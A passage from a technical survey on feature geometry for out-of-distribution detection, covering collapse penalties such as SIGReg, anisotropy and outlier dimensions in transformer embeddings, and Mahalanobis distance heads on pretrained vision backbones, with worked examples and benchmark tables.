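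A matrix of random noise has nearly full rank, so high rank alone cannot guarantee useful features. Accuracy on known classes is also only weak evidence of how well a model detects novel inputs.

### Penalties that keep directions in use

Several methods add a loss term that penalizes collapse directly. VICReg penalizes any coordinate of the embedding whose standard deviation over a batch falls below a set value. It also penalizes covariance between coordinates, because an embedding (t, t, t) has variance in every coordinate but uses only one direction. Barlow Twins computes the correlation of every coordinate in one view with every coordinate in the other and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity. The ones on the diagonal make each coordinate stable across views, and the zeros elsewhere keep the coordinates from duplicating each other.

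Covariances miss some forms of redundancy. If t has a standard normal distribution, then t and (t² − 1)/√2 both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero. Yet the second is a function of the first, so all the points lie on a parabola.

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue for a stricter target, that embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same variance in every direction. One of their arguments is that a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights is biased against tasks that depend on low-variance features. For example, it needs a weight of 100 to make full use of a feature with a standard deviation of 0.01. Das and Chaudhari object that this argument holds only for the worst possible task, and that natural tasks may benefit from uneven features. The worst case seems more relevant for novelty detection, since nobody knows in advance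 in which direction a novel input will differ.

LeJEPA combines a loss for matching views with a penalty called SIGReg. SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and compares each set of projections with a standard normal distribution. For a direction a, it averages e^{it(a·z)} over the embeddings z in the batch. For a standard normal this average would be e^{−t²/2}, and SIGReg penalizes the squared difference over a range of t. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution whose projection onto every direction is standard normal must itself be a multivariate standard normal.

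This penalty let Balestriero and LeCun remove the teacher network that DINO relies on to prevent collapse. A linear classifier on a frozen ViT-H/14 reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, and about 50 smaller networks of eight types each reached between 91.5% and 95% on a ten-class subset.

The Gaussian target may also preserve distances between rare inputs better. In the one-factor example of the previous section, evenly spread features put the values 3 and 6 only 0.0014 apart. If the features must instead be standard normal and preserve the order of the values, the values don't change and stay 3 apart. This assumes that training reaches the target, and later work casts doubt on that.

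Das and Chaudhari searched for batches of 256 embeddings that used only some of their 64 dimensions but had a low SIGReg penalty. A statistical test based on SIGReg accepted all the batches confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. Along a random direction, the variance of Gaussian embeddings confined to r of d dimensions differs from 1 by a random amount with variance 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). For 48 of 64 dimensions, this is 0.010. Estimating a variance from 256 samples produces an error with variance of about 2/256, or 0.008, so the collapse is hard to distinguish from sampling error. Using more directions did not make the collapse detectable, but using a batch of 1,024 did.

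The weakness also appeared in training. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ² for covariance eigenvalues λ, is another measure of effective dimension. It would be 64 for the target, but in a LeJEPA network trained on Tiny-ImageNet it was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) found that explicit penalties generally kept the effective rank high, but one run with SIGReg stayed at a low rank because the penalty's gradient was too weak relative to the rest of the loss.

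Das and Chaudhari also argue that the two parts of LeJEPA's loss conflict. When an image is ambiguous, the embeddings of its views point in different directions, and shortening them reduces the mismatch. Length then depends on direction, which an isotropic Gaussian does not allow. Their replacement penalty, PolarReg, fixes the distributions of lengths and angles but lets length and angle depend on each other. After 400 epochs on ImageNet, a ViT-L trained with PolarReg reached 78.8% accuracy, versus 77.0% for VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA. In a smaller experiment with an earlier version of PolarReg, adding a constraint that length and direction be independent lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 80.0%.

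The best target distribution may depend on the data. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) argues that the argument for a Gaussian does not apply to factors such as viewing direction, whose values lie on a sphere. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) replaces the Gaussian with a uniform distribution on a sphere.

### What a distance head can recover

If the backbone has completely lost a direction, shifting an input along it doesn't change the feature vector, so the distance between the original and shifted inputs is zero under any head.

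By contrast, a small shift along a weak direction can add a lot to the squared Mahalanobis distance. This distance is the sum of y²/λ over the main directions, where y is the shift along a direction and λ is the variance of the training features there. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.01/0.0001 = 100 along a direction with variance 0.0001, but only 0.01 along one with variance 1. Euclidean distance treats the two shifts alike. In the earlier example with 768 features, the squared distances of familiar inputs had a standard deviation of about 39, so only the first shift would be noticeable.

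Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, show how much weak directions can contribute to novelty detection. They used a ResNet trained with labels on CIFAR-10 and took photographs of house numbers as novel inputs. The nine strongest of the network's 512 directions gave 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But the Mahalanobis distance detected novel inputs better on the 503 weak directions, with an AUROC of 0.94, than on the nine strong ones, with 0.88. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) applies the same idea to subtle defects in images, keeping only the directions with the least variance.

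This works only if novel inputs move farther along the weak directions than training inputs do. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) point out that a backbone may suppress a direction for novel and training inputs alike. Many implementations also add a constant to every variance for numerical stability, which limits how much a weak direction can contribute. Adding 0.01 in the example above reduces the contribution from 100 to about 1. The variances also come from the downstream training features, so a backbone that spreads its pretraining images over every direction may still confine a set of X-rays to a few.

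Yang and colleagues ran one of the more direct tests of whether rank matters for detection, although they trained their networks with labels. On six of eight single-domain datasets, the effective rank of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features fell to roughly the number of classes. They then added a training loss that made the network also predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 runs, for example from 8.1 to 15.9 on satellite images. For novel inputs from other domains, the average FPR95 fell by 11.6 percentage points with the Mahalanobis distance and by 12.9 with a nearest-neighbour score.

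The experiment does not isolate rank as the cause, because the added loss also supplied information from DINOv2. Extra directions filled with noise would have raised the rank without helping.

By contrast, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) cites an experiment that controlled how strongly a classifier's features collapsed. Stronger collapse improved the detection of novel inputs but hurt generalization to them. Both results are plausible because tight clusters leave more empty space around them, which helps detection if novel inputs fall into that space but not if the backbone pulls them into the clusters too.

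Das and Chaudhari tested a score for self-supervised networks based only on the length of the embedding. On a ViT-B trained with PolarReg on ImageNet, short embeddings identified galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.95, and heavily pixelated images with 0.99. The score missed mild blur and changes in contrast, which the network had learned to ignore through the augmentations.

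The short embeddings of novel images are a problem for a density head. With 256 coordinates of variance 1, a typical familiar embedding has a length of about 16 and a squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean of about 256. A novel image whose embedding has a length of 15 has a squared distance of 225, so a head that fits a single Gaussian would rate it as more familiar than a typical training image. Measuring the distance to the closest class mean may avoid this error, provided the class means lie well away from the centre.

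## Anisotropy and outlier dimensions in transformer embeddings

A backbone can preserve a difference between inputs that barely affects the distances a head measures. This often happens in transformers, which most language backbones and many vision backbones use. Their feature vectors tend to be anisotropic, meaning that they spread unevenly over directions, so even unrelated inputs have similar vectors. Often a few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, also have values or variances far larger than the rest.

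### Two measures that can disagree

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between n random pairs of vectors,

A = (1/n) Σ_i cos(x_i, y_i).

A would be about 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, and near 1 if they all lay in a narrow cone.

The other measure uses the covariance matrix, since a distribution is isotropic if it has the same variance in every direction. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, turn this into a score between 0 and 1. If λ stands for the variances along the main directions of d-dimensional features, their formula simplifies to

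IsoScore = (k − 1)/(d − 1), with k = (Σλ)²/Σλ².

Here k is the participation ratio, the same effective dimension that Das and Chaudhari computed for LeJEPA. If five of nine directions have equal variance and the other four have none, k is 5 and IsoScore is 0.5.

Average cosine and IsoScore give conflicting results when the features have a large mean. For 768 independent features, each with mean 3 and variance 1, the average cosine is about 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, which suggests strong anisotropy, but IsoScore is 1, the highest possible score. The measures also conflict when the feature vectors lie along a single line, split evenly between the two sides of the origin. Half the pairs then have a cosine of 1 and half have −1, so the average is 0, which suggests perfect isotropy, but IsoScore is also 0, the lowest possible score.

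Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, found the same disagreement in trained networks. They fine-tuned BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, with a penalty on the average cosine similarity. The penalty moved the mean of the features, mostly in one coordinate, but the variance stayed extremely uneven. The last layers scored between 0.004 and 0.007 on a version of IsoScore that is reliable for small samples.

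Some papers, such as *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), report both the average cosine and the length of the mean vector divided by the average vector length. This ratio adds little if the vectors have similar lengths, because the average cosine is then roughly the square of the ratio. Neither number can be used to detect a coordinate with mean zero and a huge variance.

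Which measure matters depends on the head. Adding the same vector to every feature vector changes the cosines but doesn't change Euclidean or Mahalanobis distances, or any kernel computed from them. Uneven variance distorts Euclidean distance and the kernels that use it.

### From GPT-2 to current language models

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between random words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, a recurrent language model. Every layer above the input was anisotropic in all three. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. A raw cosine is hard to interpret without this baseline, since a similarity of 0.95 between two uses of a word is high if random words average 0 but low if they average 0.99.

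Rudman and colleagues later found much lower average cosine similarities. They suspected sampling noise in the earlier work, which used about 1,000 samples, compared with their 250,000 pairs. Noise seems too small to explain the gap, since the average of 1,000 independent cosines has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Differences in the texts or the choice of tokens are more likely causes.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the anisotropy to a handful of coordinates. A cosine is a sum over coordinates,

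cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (||u|| ||v||),

so its average splits exactly into one contribution per coordinate. They computed these contributions for 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia, in four models with 768 coordinates each. They then removed the largest contributors and calculated how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining coordinates could explain (r²).

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three | r² without the top coordinate | r² without the top three |
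|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

In Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate contributed more than about a tenth.

The shares and the r² values describe different problems. A coordinate that is large but constant pushes every cosine towards 1 without changing which pairs are most similar. A low r² means the coordinate also varies enough to determine the ranking. In BERT's layer 11, removing one of the 768 coordinates almost completely changed which tokens counted as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

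The size of a coordinate is also a poor guide to its importance for the model. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. That coordinate makes up about 99% of a typical vector's squared length, yet setting it to zero hardly changed XLNet's predictions. Zeroing GPT-2's outlier dimensions also had little effect, while the mismatch between size and importance was milder in BERT. Many of these coordinates responded to punctuation or to a token's position, so a head that relies on them would mainly measure those features.

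More recent measurements vary widely. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the average cosine similarity in Llama models jumps at the second layer and then falls. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six large language models and reports that the embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B are about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model. A figure for one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

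Training for similarity reduces the problem. Sentence encoders such as SBERT are language models fine-tuned with a contrastive loss, which *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes as aligning cosine similarity with meaning. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) measured average cosine similarities of 0.3 to 0.5 for SBERT on invoice descriptions, and far higher ones for DeBERTa, a general language model.

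### Rare tokens and the softmax loss

An early explanation blames the way language models learn to predict tokens. The model scores each token k by the product h·w_k, where h is the feature vector for the context and w_k is the token's output vector. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_k. One training step of size η then changes the output vector of every wrong token by

−η · p_k · h,

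and that of the right token by +η(1 − p_k)h. A rare token is almost never the right answer, so nearly every step pushes its vector away from h. If the context vectors share a direction, the vectors of all rare tokens drift the opposite way together. Many models also use the output vectors to represent input tokens, which carries the drift into the first layer.

Token frequency affects how token vectors develop. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed token vectors through the later stages of training and measured each one's distance from its average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one. Bernas and colleagues suggest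 that EuroBERT's balanced mix of languages and its different training task weaken the effect. The experiment does not measure how much of the anisotropy in deeper layers comes from frequency.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested the rare-word explanation on models without a large vocabulary. ByT5 and CANINE-c read and predict bytes or characters, so they have no rare-word embeddings for training to push away, yet they were at least as anisotropic as ordinary language models. Some bytes are also rare in English text, so this result does not entirely rule out frequency as a cause. The speech results are harder to attribute to frequency, since every layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2.

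### Whether self-attention is the cause

Godey and colleagues argue that self-attention, the step in which each token collects information from other tokens, causes anisotropy. Each token i has a query vector q_i and a key vector k_i. A softmax over the products q_i·k_j determines the weight that token i gives to each token j.

In an untrained transformer block with BERT's settings, adding the same vector to all of the random inputs made the attention weights concentrate on fewer tokens as that vector grew longer. The outputs were also slightly more anisotropic than the inputs, whatever the vector's length. Over successive training checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and average key increasingly pointed in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones, while attention became sharper.

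A little algebra suggests how a shared direction could help the network concentrate its attention. Write each query as the average query plus a remainder, q̄ + a_i, and each key as k̄ + b_j. The score becomes

q_i·k_j = (q̄·k̄ + a_i·k̄) + q̄·b_j + a_i·b_j.

The part in brackets is the same for every j, so the softmax cancels it. The term q̄·b_j does not depend on i, so an average query with a large norm makes every token attend to the same few others. The alignment of q̄ and k̄ adds only to the part in brackets, so it cannot sharpen attention by itself, although Godey and colleagues claim that it does.

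Their own measurements include exceptions to the title's claim. Among the vision transformers, MiT was isotropic and ViT had a low average cosine in every layer. Machina and Mercer's *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024) reports that the large Pythia language models also have isotropic embeddings. Nor is self-attention necessary for anisotropy. ELMo is anisotropic without it, and *Lost in State Space* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.9999 in the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that uses a recurrent state instead. Self-attention is best seen as one of several pressures towards a shared direction, and some transformers stay isotropic despite it.

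*Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Godey and colleagues, acknowledges that the experiment with untrained blocks does not account for training. All of these results use average cosine similarity, so they describe the mean of the features more than the spread around it.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Some language models have extreme activations at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found single activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Their values barely change with the text, and the model does not work properly without them. The tokens with these activations also become attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention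 despite having little meaning.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the connection in Llama and Qwen models to normalization, which rescales each vector before the attention step. For example, if one coordinate of a 4,096-coordinate vector is 1,000 and the rest are about 1, the root mean square is about 15.7. Dividing by this gives about 64 for the large coordinate and 0.06 for the others, so the result is almost the same whatever the text. The network can easily learn to send attention to such a constant vector.

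Researchers still disagree about how the large values arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they appear abruptly in one layer and then make the model's representations less diverse. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they appear once a single input channel of that layer passes a threshold. It also argues that an earlier explanation relies on an assumption that holds for only a few models.

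A large value in one coordinate cancels out of Euclidean distance if every vector has the same value there. It can distort the distance if only some tokens have it and a head averages the vectors of all tokens in a text. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in that coordinate and the others have about 0, the average is about 100 for a text of ten tokens and 10 for a text of a hundred. The distance between the two texts then mainly reflects their difference in length. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, massive activations occur only in intermediate layers, so features from the last layer may avoid this problem. The figures for GPT-2 and XLNet show that a last layer can still have outlier dimensions.

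### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that some patch vectors are unusually long, mostly in areas with little content, such as plain background. This happens with both supervised and self-supervised pretraining. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses these patches to store intermediate results, so their vectors describe that part of the image less well.

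One remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. A network trained with them does its internal computation in the registers, and the long patch vectors disappear. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar effect without retraining by finding the neurons that create the long vectors and editing their activations.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) examines the problem across several architectures. It counts the 2% of a model's tokens with the largest norms as outliers, so every model has some by definition. Because this cutoff alone cannot show that a model needs registers, the study also compares how similar the outliers and the other tokens are.

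Long patch vectors can distort a head that uses the average of all patches. If five of an image's 256 patches have vectors ten times as long as the rest, those five account for about a sixth of the total length. They account for more of the average if they point the same way while the others partly cancel. If the number of such patches depends on the amount of empty background, an ordinary object on a plain wall could look novel.

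### Two points that Euclidean distance ranks wrongly

A two-feature example shows how an outlier dimension can distort a head's uncertainty estimates. The training features have mean (50, 0) and standard deviations of 5 and 0.5. Point A, at (55, 0), is an ordinary input, one standard deviation from the mean in the first feature. Point B, at (50, 2), is a novel input, four standard deviations from the mean in the second.

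Euclidean distance from the mean orders A and B incorrectly, at 5 and 2. Mahalanobis distance orders them correctly, at 1 and 4. Cosine similarity with the mean also orders them correctly, at 1 and 0.9992, but a seemingly strict threshold such as 0.99 would accept both points.

A GP usually measures similarity with a radial kernel, exp(−distance²/(2ℓ²)). If the length scale ℓ is 5, the similarity to the mean is 0.61 for A and 0.92 for B. With one noiseless training point at the mean and a prior variance of 1, the GP's posterior variance is one minus the square of this similarity, which is 0.63 for A but only 0.15 for B, the novel point. More training data would lower both variances, but B's shift of 2 would still be less than half a length scale. Giving each coordinate its own length scale, 5 and 0.5, leaves A's similarity at 0.61 and reduces B's to 0.0003.

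### What each correction can destroy

Several simple transformations reduce the influence of outlier dimensions, but some also hide novel inputs. The table adds a novel point C at (70, 0), four standard deviations from the mean along the large coordinate. It gives each point's Euclidean distance from the mean after each transformation.

| Correction | A (ordinary) | B (novel) | C (novel) |
|---|---|---|---|
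| None | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Centring | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Standardizing | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Whitening | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Removing the top component | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit-length normalization | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Centring subtracts the mean of the training embeddings from every embedding. This changes cosines but not distances, and it loses no information. If a system instead subtracts the mean of each incoming batch, it can erase the evidence that the whole batch comes from a new domain.

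Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This corrects the order of A and B, but it gives every coordinate equal influence, even one that contains only faint noise. It also doesn't remove correlations between coordinates.

Whitening removes the correlations as well. It rotates the features onto their principal directions and divides each rotated feature by its standard deviation, after which Euclidean distance equals Mahalanobis distance. Whitening can hide differences between classes. If two classes are centred 20 apart along one direction, each with a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation in that direction is about 10, so whitening leaves the centres only about 2 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in another direction is unchanged and can now outweigh the class difference. Whitening with the variance within classes avoids this.

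Whitening also needs enough data. With 700 training vectors in 768 dimensions, at least 69 directions have no measured variance, and whitening would divide by zero. Rudman and Eickhoff face the same problem when they compute isotropy from small batches. They solve it with shrinkage, which mixes the batch's covariance matrix with one from a much larger sample.

None of these three corrections changes a Mahalanobis distance that uses the full covariance matrix, provided the head re-estimates that matrix afterwards and adds no constant for stability. The corrections matter mainly for cosine scores, nearest-neighbour scores and radial kernels.

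All-but-the-top subtracts the mean and deletes the directions with the most variance, by default about one per hundred dimensions. In the example, it makes C indistinguishable from the mean because it deletes the only direction in which C is unusual.

Unit-length normalization divides each vector by its own length. It hides C too, because C points the same way as the mean. It discards any novelty that shows only in the length, as with the short embeddings that Das and Chaudhari found for galaxies and X-rays. If one coordinate makes up nearly all of the length, normalization also leaves that coordinate almost constant and shrinks the others. Even if the vectors are centred first, (50, 2) and (50, 0.01) become the same vector after normalization, although only one of them is unusual.

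Timkey and van Schijndel compared most of these corrections by how well cosines between words matched human similarity ratings after each correction, on four datasets. Standardizing was the most reliable and helped in all but the early layers of BERT. Centring helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions also have very high variance. All-but-the-top did poorly in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and its results depended heavily on how many directions it removed. Replacing each value by its rank within the vector helped everywhere, though often less than standardizing. These improvements are only indirect evidence about novelty detection, but they show that the last layers keep useful information that raw cosines don't reflect.

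### Evidence that anisotropy can help a task

A network may perform better with uneven features. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks with the loss

L = L_task + λ · (1 − isotropy),

where isotropy is their version of IsoScore. A negative λ rewards features for being less isotropic. With negative values, the average result over five runs improved in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task. Most gains were small. BERT's F1 score on a question-answering dataset rose from 87.0 to 87.8, but its accuracy on classifying film reviews rose only from 92.4% to 92.7%, which is within one standard deviation. DistilBERT lost more than a percentage point on one task. The method also had two extra settings to tune, which could produce some small gains by chance.

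Rudman and Eickhoff explain the trend by citing work that finds isotropy incompatible with tight clusters, which make classification easier. Isotropic Batch Normalization, an earlier remedy that applies a partial form of whitening before BERT's classifier, improved BERT's results only minimally, which fits this explanation. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that they tested only fine-tuning, so a network pretrained to be isotropic might behave differently.

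The measurements of intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the features vary, may matter more for novelty detection than the accuracies. Rewarding isotropy raised the intrinsic dimension, and rewarding anisotropy lowered it. Rewarding anisotropy helped most of the classifiers, but it may also remove variation that a density or GP head needs.

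## Density heads on pretrained vision features

A density head gives an input a high novelty score if few training features lie near the input's features. For pretrained vision backbones, the usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A user can fit it without retraining the backbone, and outlier dimensions distort it less than they do Euclidean distance. It detects novel images very well on some backbones but misses many on others with similar accuracy.

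### Fitting a Mahalanobis head

The head needs the downstream task's labelled training images and one pass through the backbone:

1. Compute the feature vector z of every training image, normally from the layer just before the classifier.
2. Average the vectors of each class k to get the class mean μ_k.
3. Subtract each vector's class mean and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the remainders together.
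4. Add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ so that it has an inverse, and invert it.
5. For a new image, compute the squared distance to every class mean and take the smallest.

The squared distance to class k is

MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k),

and the novelty score is min_k MD_k(z).

The classes share one covariance matrix because most have too few images to estimate a separate one. ImageNet has about 1,200 images per class and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a matrix for a single class would have no inverse.

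The method treats the features of each class as Gaussian, with the same covariance for all classes. If that were true, the ideal classifier would apply a softmax to a linear function of the features, as the last layer of most classifiers does. But a network can have such a layer without having Gaussian features. Kamoi and Kobayashi call the shared covariance implausible. A softmax layer compares features with class weights by inner products, so the features of each class tend to spread outwards from the origin in their own direction.

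Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* that a few unusual training images can also distort the matrix by inflating the variance along some directions, which makes the distance less sensitive there. Suppose the features have a variance of 1 along one direction, except that 1% of the training images lie 30 units from the mean, half on each side. The estimated variance is then about 10, so if a novel input lies 4 units from the mean along that direction, this adds about 1.6 to its squared distance instead of 16.

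### Marginal, relative and nearest-neighbour scores

The marginal Mahalanobis distance ignores the labels and fits one Gaussian to all the training features, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

MD₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀).

A distance that ignores class labels is appropriate if the training features form a single cloud. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that, on their CIFAR-10 network, this distance detected house numbers as well as the class-based one did (AUROC 0.94 for both), so the labels did not improve detection in that case.

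Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract the marginal distance from the class-based one:

RMD(z) = min_k MD_k(z) − MD₀(z).

Up to constants, this relative distance is a likelihood ratio that measures how much worse the features fit the nearest class than the training set as a whole. In a direction where all the class means coincide, both distances contain the same term, which cancels. The relative distance is therefore a good choice only if such directions contain little evidence of novelty.

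An example shows what each distance can miss. Two equally large classes have means (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and both features have variance 1 within each class. Over the whole training set, the first feature has variance 101 and the second has variance 1.

| Input | Nearest class | Marginal | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), ordinary | 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 100 | 0 | 100 |
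| (10, 4), unusual in the second feature | 16 | 17.0 | −1.0 |

The marginal distance fails to flag the input midway between the classes, because that point is the mean of the whole training set. The relative distance fails to flag the input that is unusual only in the second feature, which does not separate the classes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. The method divides each feature vector by its length and scores a new image by the Euclidean distance to its k-th nearest training vector. This works for classes of any shape, but it gives every direction equal weight and needs all the training vectors at test time. For ImageNet with 768 features, these vectors take up about 3.7 gigabytes, compared with about 5 megabytes for the class means and covariance matrix.

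*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) also scales every vector to length 1, but then fits the ordinary Mahalanobis head. This should help if differences in length are mostly unrelated to novelty.

### The early case for pretrained transformers

Early experiments suggested that large-scale pretraining might supply most of what a distance head needs. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned pretrained backbones on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the novel set. This is a near shift because the two sets contain similar small photographs but different classes. The previous best AUROC on this task was about 0.85. Every backbone in the table except DINO was pretrained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes.

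| Backbone | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 combined with a ResNet-50 | 91.7% | 0.962 | 0.921 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.4% | 0.953 | 0.902 |
| BiT R101x3, a large ResNet | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| BiT R50x1, a smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| DINO ViT-B/16, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 0.888 | 0.813 |
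| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 0.931 | 0.888 |

Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 0.96.

On the ViT, even softmax confidence beat the previous record, so much of the gain came from the fine-tuned features rather than from the distance. Accuracy does not explain the ranking, since the larger BiT model was slightly more accurate than the ViT-B/16 but had a clearly lower AUROC. Attention is probably not the reason either, because MLP-Mixer has no self-attention and almost matched the ViT. Pretraining labels seem to help. The ViT whose training was stopped early was about as accurate as DINO but had a higher AUROC, though this comparison involves only one pair of backbones.

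The pretraining data also made the task easier. ImageNet-21k has labelled pictures of cars, dogs and ships, so the backbones had already been trained on most of the classes that counted as novel.

Fort and colleagues plotted the features of two familiar classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one novel class, automobiles, in two dimensions. In a small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100, the classes overlapped. A ViT that was pretrained but not fine-tuned separated them well, but the automobiles got clearly higher Mahalanobis scores only after fine-tuning changed the distances.

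The three-class projection is only an illustration, but Ren and colleagues found the same pattern on the full test. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.67 on a frozen ViT-B/16 and 0.94 after fine-tuning.

Even distances computed on fine-tuned features may miss information that those features contain about novel classes. Fort and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a ViT's features with one labelled image from each novel class, and the AUROC rose to 0.987. With ten images per class, it reached 0.995. Developers rarely have such examples, and without them they cannot tell which feature directions a detector should weight more heavily.

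### Twelve backbones tuned on ImageNet

The success on CIFAR does not carry over to every backbone. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) compared twelve vision transformers whose last stage of training was on ImageNet. ImageNet was the familiar set, and the novel images came from five other datasets. The table gives the FPR95 in percent, averaged over those five datasets, for some of the backbones and for all twelve together. The last column covers a variant that divides each vector by a chosen power of its length.

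| Backbone | Training before ImageNet | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Unit length | Tuned length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 44.8 | 25.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 53.7 | 35.7 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| ViT-B | none | 56.5 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B | captions, then ImageNet-12k | 49.0 | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| DeiT3-L | ImageNet-22k | 58.1 | 36.6 | 34.2 | 33.4 |
| Mean of all twelve | | 52.7 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |

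On average, all the distance scores beat softmax confidence by a wide margin. The nearest-neighbour score averaged 40.1, while the relative distance and the plain Mahalanobis distance both averaged 37.2. The choice of backbone mattered far more than the Mahalanobis variant. Plain Mahalanobis ranged from 25.3 to 45.7 across backbones, while the variants' means differed by less than two points.

Broader pretraining appears to help, since the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k did ten points better than the one without it. ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to FPR95. BEiT v2, another transformer, was more accurate than the ViT-L (85.5% against 83.6%), but its FPR95 was higher, at 40.2.

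Averages over five datasets also hide large differences between shifts. With the plain Mahalanobis distance, the ViT-L, the best backbone in this comparison, missed only 2.8% of the novel images in iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, but 60.7% of those in SSB-Hard. SSB-Hard is the hardest near-shift test, and its classes resemble those of ImageNet.

### Feature length

Müller and Hein trace much of the variation between backbones to the lengths of their feature vectors. They compared two strong ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of novel images that its makers checked for ImageNet objects. SwinV2-B had 87.1% accuracy and an FPR95 of 58.2%. A ViT-B trained with AugReg, a mix of augmentation and regularization, was less accurate (84.5%) but had a much lower FPR95 (31.3%).

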